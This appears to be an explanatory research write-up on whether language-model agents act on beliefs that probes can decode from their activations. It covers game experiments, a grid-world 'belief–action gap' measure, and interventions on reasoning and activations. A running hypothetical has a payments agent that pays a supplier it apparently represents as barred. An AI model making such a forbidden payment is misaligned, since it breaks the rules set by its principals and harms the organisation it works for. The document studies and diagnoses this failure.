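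In four of five tests, linear probes recovered hidden facts about the games more accurately than the models stated them. The tests covered the simple game, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. To check whether the probes were doing the inference, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw payoffs and moves. This predictor stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the model had done part of the inference for these itself. The predictor nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, because estimating that mostly requires counting past moves.

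The researchers then calculated the best response to the decoded belief. If *b*(*a*′) is the probability that the opponent plays *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) is the model's payoff from playing *a* against it, the best response is the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *b*(*a*′) *u*(*a*, *a*′), summed over the opponent's actions

Playing this action would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

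This is strong evidence of poor play but weaker evidence of an unused belief. In one of the study's example prompts, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The experiment draws payoffs independently at random, so one action is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. A model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare the payoffs, and its belief about the opponent is irrelevant. Restricting the analysis to games in which the best action depends on what the opponent does would measure the use of the belief more directly.

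An agent's belief can affect its decision and still be outweighed by an unrelated bias. Some of Llama's bad choices came from a preference for the label "A". It often gave "A" a probability above 90% when that was the best response, but gave "B" a much lower probability when "B" was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the preference stayed with the letter. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced, though it did not consistently raise payoffs across the games.

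Steering the model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent had a weak effect on its choices. In the simple game, the choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the result was close to chance. Sobotka and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they consider compatible. The model may be poor at turning an accurate belief into an action, or the action may depend on a richer representation that the probe captures only in part. They steered with the probes' own weights, which could also have weakened the effect if the direction that best reads a belief differs from the one that best changes it.

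An agent can also act as if it had a fact that is hard to decode. In the hardest version of the simple game, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the type could barely be decoded. Llama still chose the best response 94% of the time, possibly by using past moves and payoffs directly.

The gap was smaller in a newer model. GPT-5.4 mini could have improved its payoff by choosing the best response to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly did not prefer particular letters.

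### The belief–action gap in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap before and after an agent reasoned. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. At every step it saw the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions to move in.

Probes estimated what the agent represented about its position, the key and the door. The researchers combined their outputs into a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s*. A separate model inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each state. Writing *V*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that action *a* leads to, and *a*ₜ for the action the agent took, the belief–action gap is

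*R* = maxₐ Σ *q*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *q*(*s*) *V*(*s*, *a*ₜ), with both sums over *s*

It measures how much value the agent gave up compared with the best action under its own decoded belief. Suppose the payments agent represents an 80% chance that the supplier is barred, and values the outcomes like this:

| | Supplier barred (80%) | Supplier active (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10 | 2 | −7.6 |
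| Hold | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

If the agent pays, the gap is −0.2 − (−7.6) = 7.4. If it represented only a 5% chance of a bar, paying would have an expected value of 1.4 and holding −0.95, so paying would leave no gap. Paying would still be a mistake, but the mistake would come from the agent's belief.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 for actions forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for actions chosen afterwards. The decoded belief became less certain, with its entropy rising from 1.494 to 2.085. The probes' accuracy on the agent's exact position in unfamiliar states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

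The belief may look less certain after reasoning partly because the probes read it from different tokens. They used the last three tokens of the prompt before reasoning and the last three tokens of the reasoning afterwards, when the agent was about to write a direction. Those later tokens might no longer encode the agent's position, but attention could still retrieve it from the grid. The gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both times, so probe errors alone do not explain the improvement.

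The inferred values are a weaker part of the measurement. The researchers fitted one value model to the choices made before reasoning and another to those made afterwards. On new states, the first model predicted 29.2% of the agent's actions and the second predicted 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four possible actions. A large gap before reasoning may therefore be partly due to a poorly fitting value model. Each model also has its own scale, so the two gaps are not strictly in the same units.

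In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues tracked which action the agent preferred by forcing it to choose at up to 80 points in each stretch of reasoning. The preference switched six times on average and settled at a median of 49% of the way through. The probability of the final action rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. When the agent clearly committed to an action in the text, its preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

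The researchers asked the model about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door throughout 46 decisions. Its preferred action changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any answer was correct. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good action to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. The model could therefore report the local facts and still come to prefer a worse move. However, the questions did not cover its plan for reaching the goal, which may have been where it went wrong.

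The clearest examples are three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. The fact was accessible in each case, but the question may have made the model examine the grid in a way it had not when choosing its move.

### Transplanted reasoning and edited activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested what could change the agent's choice. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. In a separate test, they added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. They then edited activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, from which a nonlinear reader could predict how decided the agent was.

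| Intervention | Forced choice became the intended action |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from another decision, cut at about 90% | 68.9% |
| A sentence endorsing the second choice | 62.5–100%, depending on the agent's confidence |
| Steering towards an action | 3.6% |
| A random direction of equal size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations | 0% |
| Replacing all activations in the window at the best layer | 20.8% |

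The written reasoning clearly affected the choice. For a payments agent, a note in step 7 that "all checks are complete" could affect the decision more than the status in the original record. But the text experiments used a strong intervention. If the last sentence before a forced choice names the correct move, the model may just repeat it. The sentence's content did matter, since a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, but ordinary reasoning rarely contains such a direct instruction.

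Text can affect the model only through its activations, so the contrast with the activation edits does not show that text controls the agent and activations do not. Transplanting reasoning changes activations at every layer and at hundreds of tokens, whereas the edits covered at most 12 tokens, and the model could still retrieve its original reasoning from earlier tokens. The researchers had also chosen where to edit because activations there revealed how decided the agent was, which is different from revealing the action it favoured. They had no steering direction known to work in this model, and they caution that the failed edits do not prove the information was unused.

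### Explaining the payment to the barred supplier

Four explanations could account for a payment that follows a positive probe reading, and each predicts something different about what would make the agent hold the payment:

| Explanation | Expected evidence from the activations | What should make the agent hold the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not retrieve the bar when it chose | The bar is readable earlier, but not where the agent decides | Repeating the supplier's status just before step 9 |
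| The agent did not see that the bar was relevant | The bar is readable in step 9, but a probe for forbidden payments does not fire | Connecting the status with the rule |
| Something else outweighed the bar | Both are readable, and the bar already makes holding more likely | Removing the competing pressure |
| The probe supplied the fact | The probe fails when the list of barred suppliers changes | Stating the status, because the model had not worked it out |

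To test for a failure of retrieval, the researcher can block attention from the tokens of step 9 to the register's reply. If the probability of holding does not change, the agent was not using the reply directly at that step, although it might have copied the status into later tokens. She can then add the sentence "The register lists this supplier as barred" to a copy of the run. A comparison sentence, such as one giving the supplier's country, shows whether any reminder would have made the agent more careful.

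If repeating the supplier's status does not change the agent's behaviour, the agent may not have connected the status with its instructions. The researcher can restate the rule as well, but a rule about barred suppliers may also prompt the agent to look up the status again. Putting the status in the sentence just before the rule makes the result easier to interpret, because then only the connection can be missing. A probe for forbidden payments, like the one Fayyazi and colleagues trained, provides separate evidence. If it fires in step 9, a missed connection is less likely.

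If other considerations outweigh a fact, the fact should still affect the probabilities of the agent's actions. In the earlier example, barring the supplier raised the chance that the agent would hold the payment from 2% to 27%, but the agent still paid. Suppose the invoice warned of a large late fee. Removing the warning should then raise the chance of holding the payment further when the supplier is barred, and above 50% if the fee was decisive. Removing it should matter much less when the supplier is active, because the agent already has no reason to hold the payment.

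The last explanation is most plausible when the register returns only a number and the instructions contain the list of barred suppliers. The researcher can randomise which numbers are on the list in each run, so that no number is barred more often than any other. A linear probe that had memorised barred numbers would then perform at chance, so a probe that still worked would probably be detecting the model's own comparison of the number with the list. If the probe fails, but the agent holds the payment when the text states that the supplier is barred, the agent probably made the payment in step 9 without having worked out that the supplier was barred, rather than knowing this and not using it.
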